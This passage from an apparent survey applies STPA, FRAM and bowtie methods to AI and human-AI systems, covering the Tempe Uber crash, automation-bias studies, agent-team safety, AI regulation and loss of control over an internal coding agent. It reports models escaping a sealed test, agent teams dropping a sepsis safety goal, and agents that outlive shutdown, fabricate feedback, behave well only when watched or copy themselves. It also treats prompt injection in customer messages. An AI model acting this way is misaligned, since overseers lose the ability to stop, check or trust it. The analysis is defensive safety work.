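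People disagree about how much the models were to blame. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, treats the Anthropic incidents as an operations failure that competent infrastructure work would prevent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem in the supply chain for tests. Anthropic's first account was similar, but in September the company said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models had been reckless and biased in weighing evidence. The replays support the revised account, but they come from Anthropic, whose models and tests were at fault. The company has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

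A sealed environment would have prevented these four incidents but not every incident of this kind. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Irregular argues that some tests still need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. It adds that a test that underestimates a model could lead a company to release it with too few safeguards.

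### Teams of agents

Each of those runs involved a single agent. When several agents share a task, it may be unclear which is responsible for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all nine running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

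(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents could not meet both goals, and teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower.

The researchers attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models tested, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. In STAMP's terms, each programmer controlled one part of the program and none enforced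 the safety constraint on the whole.

Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious, though it did not lead to more testing.

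The evidence is weaker for the other programming task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on the recommender, at about 3 points. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or avoided responsibility. Still, the results suggest that it is unsafe to assume a team will behave like an agent tested alone.

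## Hazards that arise between people and the AI they supervise

Many AI systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes. For example, a user confirms an agent's email, or a driver watches the road while the car steers. Hazard analyses often list this person only as a safeguard. In STPA, analysts treat the person as a controller who can also take unsafe control actions, and they examine why a sensible person might take them.

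### The person as a controller

A human controller's process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm is a set of procedures and rules of thumb, according to VTT's guide. Feedback is whatever the person sees, hears and feels, and they have to act on it early enough for the action to work.

Standard STPA does little to help analysts understand why people behave as they do. France (2017) therefore proposed an extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, in an MIT master's thesis. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) demonstrate the extension on a self-parking car in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*. One unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the computer parking the car does not react to an obstacle.

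The analysts list what the driver needs to know: whether the system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the way. They then consider how the driver could be wrong about each. For example, the system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change but misunderstood it. A driver who is unsure whether someone is behind the car may look, but one who wrongly believes that nobody is there will not.

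Finally, the analysts consider why a driver who understands the situation might still not brake, a problem that a clearer display would not solve. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may try to switch the system off instead, or may wait a moment longer for the computer to react.

Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system. In the simplest, the computer only steered. In the most advanced, it also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles. The number of possible unsafe control actions rose from 5 to 28 for the computer but stayed at about 40 for the driver (42, 41, 38 and 44). These counts don't measure how likely each action is, but they are a reason not to assume that more automation leaves the driver with fewer ways to cause an accident.

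*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) notes that the extension puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits supervision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends the method to managers and organisations, whose decisions determine what an operator can see and do.

### Automation bias, mode confusion and loss of skill

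*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. In the control loop, the bias affects how people update their process model, because they give the system's advice more weight than other feedback. *Automation complacency* is a related problem that arises one step earlier, when the feedback is available but the person has stopped looking at it.

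*Mode confusion* is a false belief about what state the system is in, so it is a flaw in the process model. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a gear lever that springs back to the same position after every shift. The lever's position doesn't show which gear the car is in, so a driver may get out believing it is in park. Audi used a similar lever but had the software apply the parking brake when the driver left, which works even if the driver is mistaken about the gear.

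*Loss of skill* affects the control algorithm and the action. A pilot who rarely flies by hand may understand an emergency and still handle it badly. The loss develops over months or years, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot measure it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber had built from a Volvo killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs how the software classified the woman.

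| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
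| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that a false alarm would not make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert. After that second, the software could not prevent a crash within its braking limits, so it planned only a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

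Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car with that braking on avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

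This left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The company knew that operators used their phones because it had caught 18 of them doing so in the previous year. Yet about five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. In STPA's terms, the managers were controlling the operators with almost no feedback. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed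 cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### What an analysis of failed parts would have missed

The car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defects. An analysis limited to failed parts would have listed only the operator's failure to watch the road. The NTSB also named her inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

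An STPA could have included these unsafe control actions:

- Software does not command braking when a pedestrian is crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Software withholds braking for one second when the operator is not watching the road.
- Managers send out a car with one operator when nobody checks whether operators watch the road.

An FMEA that counted classification errors as failures might have found the first. The second is harder to find by looking at one part at a time, because the delay seems reasonable to an engineer who assumes the operator is alert. All three are easier to write after the crash than before it. However, Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, so it had foreseen the danger and left the operator to deal with it.

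### A time budget for taking over

An analyst can calculate in advance whether a driver has time to respond. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, warns the driver of an obstacle 150 metres ahead, and can brake at 6 m/s². Stopping takes

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres.

The other 75 metres give the driver 2.5 seconds to notice the warning, look up, understand the situation and press the brake. About 20 minutes before the Tempe crash, the same operator took three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging. In the example, a three-second response would leave 60 metres for braking, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). A four-second response would increase the impact speed to about 23 metres per second (84 km/h).

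Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they were not holding a device or looking at something else, and when the alert was a sound or vibration. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a review of 51 studies, associates alerts with about 65% shorter takeover times. The operator in Tempe was watching a screen and got no alert until a fifth of a second before the impact.

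Average takeover time is the wrong basis for a safety requirement. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may take much longer and that collisions happen among these outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove. In the example, if drivers take two seconds on average but one in ten takes 3.5 seconds or more, the average driver stops in time, while the slowest tenth hit the obstacle at 19 metres per second or faster.

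Earlier warnings help only if the sensors can provide them. Giving the driver five seconds would require a warning at 225 metres, but the long-range radar on Uber's car had a range of 180 metres. Slowing the car is more effective. At 20 metres per second, the same warning at 150 metres leaves the driver 5.8 seconds. Some AI systems act so much faster than people that no such adjustment would be enough. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome for this reason.

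### Experiments with wrong advice

Doctors usually have more than a few seconds to consider an AI's suggestion, but they may still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop on those was about 28 points.

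In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written statements about how code behaves were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions, saw the AI's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong, some doctors gave up a correct answer, more often if they thought a cited source supported the AI. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no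 source supported the AI. The numbers are small, and doctors who found a wrong answer persuasive may also have been more inclined to think its sources supported it.

The published counts also show how well the doctors worked as a check on the AI. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had been right in 48 of these before they saw its answer, but in only 31 afterwards. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the AI was right. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors did with its help. A fault tree that treated the doctors' errors and the AI's as independent would have put the chance of catching an AI error at 71%, the doctors' unaided accuracy, but they caught only 34% of the AI's errors.

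The evidence for explanations, a popular remedy, is poor. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased advice on clinicians. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, so giving them a quick way to check an answer may help more than explaining it.

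Warnings look more promising. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying images of tissue. But the tissue and the diseases were fictitious, and a warning may lose its effect after months of mostly correct advice.

Experience also helps people resist wrong AI advice, but it is not enough by itself. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, only doctors with at least 11 years' experience were not misled overall. However, *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

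### Evidence that people do catch errors

Other studies are more favourable to human review. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations (0.6%) and improved more often. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers and found that they examined code labelled as AI-written as thoroughly as unlabelled code, and for longer. In the skin disease study, the doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers, a net improvement over working alone.

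These results are compatible with the less favourable ones. The 0.6% is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone, so the figure will be low for an accurate model even if people accept most of its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, experts switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and from wrong to right in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The programmers' confidence in their wrong judgements shows that reviewers can read carefully and still not recognise a mistake.

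### When a human check counts as a safeguard

A team can count the procedure "a radiologist reads every image" as a safeguard only after showing that the radiologist can catch the errors that matter.

The person needs *information* that does not come from the model. A radiologist has the X-ray, but a manager who sees only an AI-written summary has nothing to compare it with. The person also needs enough *time* to use that information before the harm occurs. The team can calculate this time in the same way as for the driver.

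*Authority* means being able to overrule the system in practice. If a hospital requires staff to follow a sepsis alert, a doctor who recognizes a false alarm may be unable to overrule it. Uber's operator in Tempe could brake at any time, so a lack of authority did not cause the crash.

A tolerable *workload* is neither too heavy nor too light. Someone who must approve hundreds of results an hour will skim them, and similar pressure may gradually weaken code review at AI companies. The NTSB notes that people are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. If ten radiologists shared the 24 to 48 collapsed lungs that the X-ray model might miss each year, each would see a miss only every two and a half to five months, which would make it hard to stay alert.

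A hospital can test this by mixing old cases the model got wrong into a realistic practice list, then counting how many the radiologists catch at their normal pace. If they catch a third, the team should use that figure in its fault tree and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the radiologist noticing, such as a limit on how long any emergency X-ray can wait.

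## Modelling AI companies and regulators as control structures

A radiologist with too many images to read can't cut the workload alone, because the hospital's managers set it. Regulators decide what the hospital must report, and legislatures decide what regulators may demand. In the 1990s Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, drew diagrams of industrial accidents with workers and equipment at the bottom, company decisions above them and government at the top. Leveson treated such levels as a single control structure. Researchers now draw the same kind of structure for public agencies that use algorithms and for companies that build AI models.

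### Licences, stop orders and incident reports

At these levels, a control action is anything an institution does to constrain the level below, such as granting a licence, setting a standard or ordering a company to stop using a model. Feedback includes incident reports, audits and complaints. An incident report only has an effect if someone acts on it, so the analyst has to find out who receives it and what that person has the power to do.

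*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for effective control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and a model of the thing it controls. For example, a regulator that can ban an AI model has a way to act, but it lacks a way to observe if it sees only the test results the developer chooses to publish.

Dobbe also explains why feedback between institutions is often poor. Organisations may change their behaviour when they expect an audit, and auditors may lack independence. Investigators tend to look for a single root cause. Staff stop using a reporting system if nobody follows up or they fear that someone will use their reports against them. Rasmussen concluded that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, so somebody has to keep checking them.

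### Public-sector algorithms

Dobbe argues that working on the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Suppose developers adjust a crime-prediction model to be fair, and a police force that already over-polices some neighbourhoods starts using it. Officers still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar case in reply to the International AI Safety Report, whose own definition of system safety includes organisational structures.

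In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and had no model of what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe thinks an analysis that included these human effects would naturally have identified the hazards. That is easier to say in hindsight, since an analyst working for an agency under pressure to stop fraud might have listed undetected fraud as the loss to prevent.

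*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise public-sector machine learning systems. The interviewees did not mention explicit safety constraints, control structures or the drift towards higher risk. Officials may overlook these concepts, but the interviews are weak evidence of that, since an official can work within a control structure without calling it one.

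de Troya and colleagues drew the structure around Avola, the Dutch city's welfare tool. Aldermen commission and approve the tool, and above them are the city council, a ministry and parliament. Citizens can also turn to an ombudsman or a court. The researchers then traced what might happen after a caseworker wrongly denies someone benefits. The complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city doesn't track error rates, so nobody may notice that many complaints have the same cause, and the developer never gets a request to fix it. An ombudsman who investigates finds that the documents mention "legal tests" but don't describe them. A civil society group that wants to sue needs evidence, which the public register doesn't supply. The scenario is hypothetical, but the gaps in the documents are real. Each institution has some power to act, and none has the feedback it would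 need.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, applies three methods to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. The agent can change the company's code, possibly including the programs that train and test AI models. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

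The researchers modelled a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from published safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and legislation. They assumed that the company already had monitoring, code review and restrictions on what the agent can run, and looked for risks that remained.

*Systems-theoretic early concept analysis* (STECA), which Fleming presented in a 2015 MIT thesis, is a method for checking a plan early in design. The analyst takes a document describing how people intend to run the system, lists each controller with its actions and feedback, and marks whatever is missing. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one from public sources. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

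The sources describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but say much less about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or replacing the model
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

California law requires quarterly summaries, as well as incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The sources don't name anyone who writes the rules that the access controls enforce. Reviewers could approve many small exceptions, each reasonable, without anyone considering their combined effect.

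The paper also reports that a senior safety officer can expand deployment by letting staff use a model before its full audit, but that the sources name nobody with matching authority to contract it. This asymmetry is not entirely clear-cut, because the paper's own list of control actions has the same officer deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clear gap is that the sources name nobody who can pull back a model already in use.

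Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that something missing from the public record may still exist inside the company. They could also have missed real gaps, because they combined documents from several companies, and a detail from one could hide its absence at the others.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a structure with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down after it has already produced harmful output. The command is valid but late. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the team may have recognised the danger but needed approval to act. A stop command prevents harm only if

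detection time + decision time + time to take effect < time until harm.

According to public sources, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a four-hour run, the reviewer sees it four hours and 20 minutes after the change. If an automated system puts the change into use within an hour, cutting the 30 minutes to five would make no difference, because only monitoring during the run could catch the change in time. Delays can be much longer, as the 2026 test incidents showed.

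The researchers generated about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. In some scenarios, even a command issued promptly fails, for example because the agent has started other processes that keep running after the agent itself stops.

### Decline without any failure

Analysts use the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM), which Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, to look for bad outcomes that arise even though every control works as designed. They divide the work into functions, such as "review the code", and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits, and what regulates it. Two functions are coupled when the output of one becomes, for example, the input or a resource of the other.

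Every function varies a little. A reviewer reads faster on a busy day, and a developer writes a vaguer instruction before a deadline. The analyst considers what happens when several coupled functions are at the lax end of their acceptable range at once. Their variations can then reinforce one another, which is the "resonance" in the name.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions and found four patterns of decline. The warning sign for correlated drift in this table comes from the paper, and the others are illustrative.

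| Pattern | How it develops | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Pressure to work faster loosens permissions, alerts and reviews together | Exceptions grow in number and age |
| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one | Nobody has retested the monitors since the upgrade |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's own code and tests become the standard for judging its later work | The agent writes a growing share of the tests |
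| Anchored review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation and confirm it instead of judging the code | Reviewers find more faults when they don't see the explanation |

Correlated drift, in which the same pressure gradually weakens several checks, can raise the overall risk much more than it raises any one check's miss rate. Suppose three independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, so one in a thousand gets past all three. If the same pressure triples each miss rate, 27 in a thousand get through, even though each check still catches seven in ten.

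The researchers discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software quality problem. They were right to report this, because a FRAM diagram has so many connections that an analyst could make almost any of them look dangerous.

FRAM is meant for work that the analyst has observed. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled how companies describe the work. They have no evidence that any of the four patterns occurs, and they did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often incidents happen.

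FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that behaves well only when monitored or writes explanations to mislead reviewers. This is a serious limit in a study of loss of control, although none of the four patterns requires such an agent. The STPA partly addresses this limit, since its scenarios include fabricated feedback and an agent that takes evasive action just before a shutdown.

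The paper recommends that companies publish summary figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and give an auditor the full data in confidence. The paper's analysis stops at the company's boundary. These disclosures would extend the feedback beyond it, but someone outside the company would still need the power to act on that feedback.

### The control loop in Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would create such a power. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. The table is one way to draw his proposal as a control loop. Its last two columns are inferences. The other details come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), except the length of the wait, which comes from *Top AI builders are telling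 us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

| Action | Who takes it | Feedback it needs | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks when training or internal use begins | Company | Its own tests and incident records | Writing and sharing the assessment |
| Test the model | Government agency or a licensed outside body | Access to the model | Length of the tests |
| Examine safety practices from inside | Embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | What staff can see | Getting a concern to someone who can act |
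| Block a release, internal use or training | Government | Assessments, test results and evaluators' findings | Administrative process |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve later ones | Company, under the law | A measure of how much stronger the model is | The delay is deliberate |

The assessments, tests and evaluators mainly supply feedback, while the block and the wait constrain what the company does. The block specifies who can restrict a model already in use, which fills a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the published frameworks.

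The wait gives the rest of the loop time to work. Suppose testing takes 40 days and a decision to block takes another 30. A 60-day wait would end ten days before the decision, while a 90-day wait would leave 20 days to spare. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which in this example would end 26 days before the tests did. The wait applies only to work on future models, so it would not prevent harm if the company used the new model to run its servers in the meantime.

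Blocking training requires even earlier feedback, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The government would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of the partly trained model. Amodei also wants the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, which would require a measure that works for every company's models.

The current arrangement is much looser. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that no new laws and no real enforcement had followed. Amodei argues that voluntary measures cannot be enough, because one company that doesn't follow them could put the public at risk.

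### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant companies shape its regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day. Amodei acknowledged in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

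The objection about cost depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so a narrow definition of "frontier" would spare most small businesses the expense. But safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small models would leave those hazards uncontrolled.

The worry about influence is harder to answer. A control diagram shows the regulator's commands going down to the company, but the company may also help write the rules, pay the testers and employ most of the experts. Anthropic has already adopted some of these measures, so a law requiring them would probably cost it less than it would cost some competitors. This is a reason to add these influences to the diagram and to have someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators, though it doesn't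 make the measures wrong.

### Whether the diagrams overstate order

Unlike a valve, a company can lobby its controller, sue it or threaten to leave, and officials bargain with companies. A neat hierarchy with the legislature at the top could also lead readers to expect rules that never take effect. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

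A defender of STAMP can reply that a regulator's command, like a car's command to its brakes, may have no effect. One reason is resistance, which analysts can record as a loss scenario. Carlucci and colleagues describe one such scenario, in which a controller knows the safe action but avoids it because of the negative personal or organisational consequences. Dobbe concedes that system safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and wants analysts to make those relationships explicit.

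This addresses the objection that the diagrams assume obedience, but not the problem of conflicting aims. STPA starts from an agreed list of losses, but institutions don't agree on one. Carlucci and colleagues took the company's point of view, so their list includes loss of revenue alongside loss of control over the company's code. A regulator would probably leave out loss of revenue.

An analyst can draw up a separate list of losses for each institution and look for places where a safeguard used by one causes a loss for another. For example, a block on training protects the public but costs the company money. The company may well challenge the block in court, so the analyst should find out whether training could continue during the case.

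## Bowtie diagrams and the upkeep of barriers

The STPA of a coding agent produced about 250 loss scenarios, probably more than a manager would read before deciding whether to release the agent. A bowtie diagram covers far less, but it shows one unwanted event and the barriers around it on a single page. It also lets the manager ask about a particular safeguard, unlike a risk matrix, which reduces each risk to a coloured cell.

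### A bowtie for an agent that handles customer records

Suppose a retailer's agent answers messages from customers logged in to the retailer's website. The agent can read, change and delete customer records, and send copies to people who ask for them. Employees can also give it instructions.

The team first names the *hazard*. In a bowtie, this word has its older sense of a potential source of harm, which here is the agent's access to customer records. The retailer wants the agent to have this access, so the aim is to control it.

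The *top event*, in the middle, is the moment when the company loses that control. The team settles on "agent deletes or sends records without authorisation". At that point a backup may still hold the deleted record, and the recipient may not have opened the copy. "Customers sue" would be too late, because nothing could then limit the damage, and "agent misreads a message" would be too early, because most misreadings are harmless. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar top event for a dam, the loss of control of the spillway gate, which comes before any flood.

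The team then lists the *threats* that could cause the top event and the *consequences* that could follow. It adds preventive barriers on the left and recovery barriers on the right. Finally, it considers what could weaken each barrier (an *escalation factor*) and how to prevent that.

| Side | Threat or consequence | Barrier | What could weaken it | What keeps it working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Message contains hidden instructions | Filter model blocks suspicious messages | Attackers find new wording | Weekly tests with new attacks |
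| Left | Message contains hidden instructions | Checking model vets each command | The hidden text also reaches the checking model | Software removes attachments before the check |
| Left | Employee gives a vague order, such as "clear out old accounts" | Software holds any deletion of more than 20 records until a second employee approves it | Second employee approves without reading | A limit on approvals per hour |
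| Right | Company loses the records for good | Hourly backups that the agent cannot alter | Backup files arrive but will not restore | Trial restorations |
| Right | Stranger reads a customer's data | Records go out as links, which staff cancel after an alarm | Recipient opens the link first | Links stay locked for 30 minutes |

### What counts as a barrier

CCPS and the Energy Institute, professional bodies in chemical and energy engineering, require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, so that teams don't add everything they do about safety to the diagram. *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* (2017) explains that an effective barrier can stop the threat completely, and that an independent barrier depends on neither the threat nor the other barriers. An auditable barrier is one that somebody can check. The filter can count as effective even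 if it misses one attack in ten, because an attack it catches goes no further.

An active barrier must detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An alarm that emails an inbox nobody reads only detects the problem. It becomes a barrier when someone is on duty to read the email and can cancel the link.

A written policy that "nobody may delete or share records without authorisation" fails these tests. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists, but the policy cannot detect or stop a deletion. Putting the same sentence in the agent's instructions may change what the agent does, but this is not independent of the threat, since hidden instructions work by getting the agent to ignore its real ones. The policy can still appear in the diagram as support for the approval step, because employees can use it to decide what to reject. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*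 warns that many bowties put such supporting measures on the main line, which makes the protection look deeper than it is.

### Published bowties for AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries and recommends bowties as a simple way for AI developers to examine their controls. In one of its two examples, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The model might do so because it has access to extra hardware or persuades someone to provide access. The preventive controls include cutting the computers off from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. The recovery controls include software that looks for copies and, again, access controls. If the model has already got past those, the team cannot assume they will be as effective the second time.

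In their other, more ordinary example, users get around a limit on requests by opening several accounts or stealing access keys, and may then collect enough of the model's output to train another model. The company can limit requests from each network address beforehand, and afterwards look for unusual activity and suspend the accounts. Suspension prevents further collection but does not recover the output the users already have.

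*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example bowtie for general-purpose models in which the top event is a model providing information on how to make a bioweapon. It lists censoring the model's output and checking customers' identities as recovery barriers. But censoring the output prevents the top event, so it belongs on the left of the diagram, as does an identity check before access. Moving both leaves the right-hand side empty, which correctly shows that little can be done after the information is out.

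A later example, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, has a similar problem. Its top event is that people lose effective control of a powerful agent, yet one of its recovery barriers is human oversight, which depends on the control they have lost. These examples are all brief illustrations, and a team drawing the full diagrams might well have noticed the errors.

### Bowties drawn by agent developers

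In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents on different product teams. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks, chose one that their team had tried to reduce in its own product, and filled in a bowtie diagram of its causes, consequences and controls on a shared online whiteboard.

Fifteen developers described restricting the agent to preset actions or answers. Fourteen had added checks on its actions, including checks by a second model, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. Nine controlled which data or tools the agent could use, and seven made users approve or revise its actions.

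Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of the controls also ran on language models. One said adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure". Another had relied on a disclaimer, which cannot stop a failure, and called it "a crappy solution".

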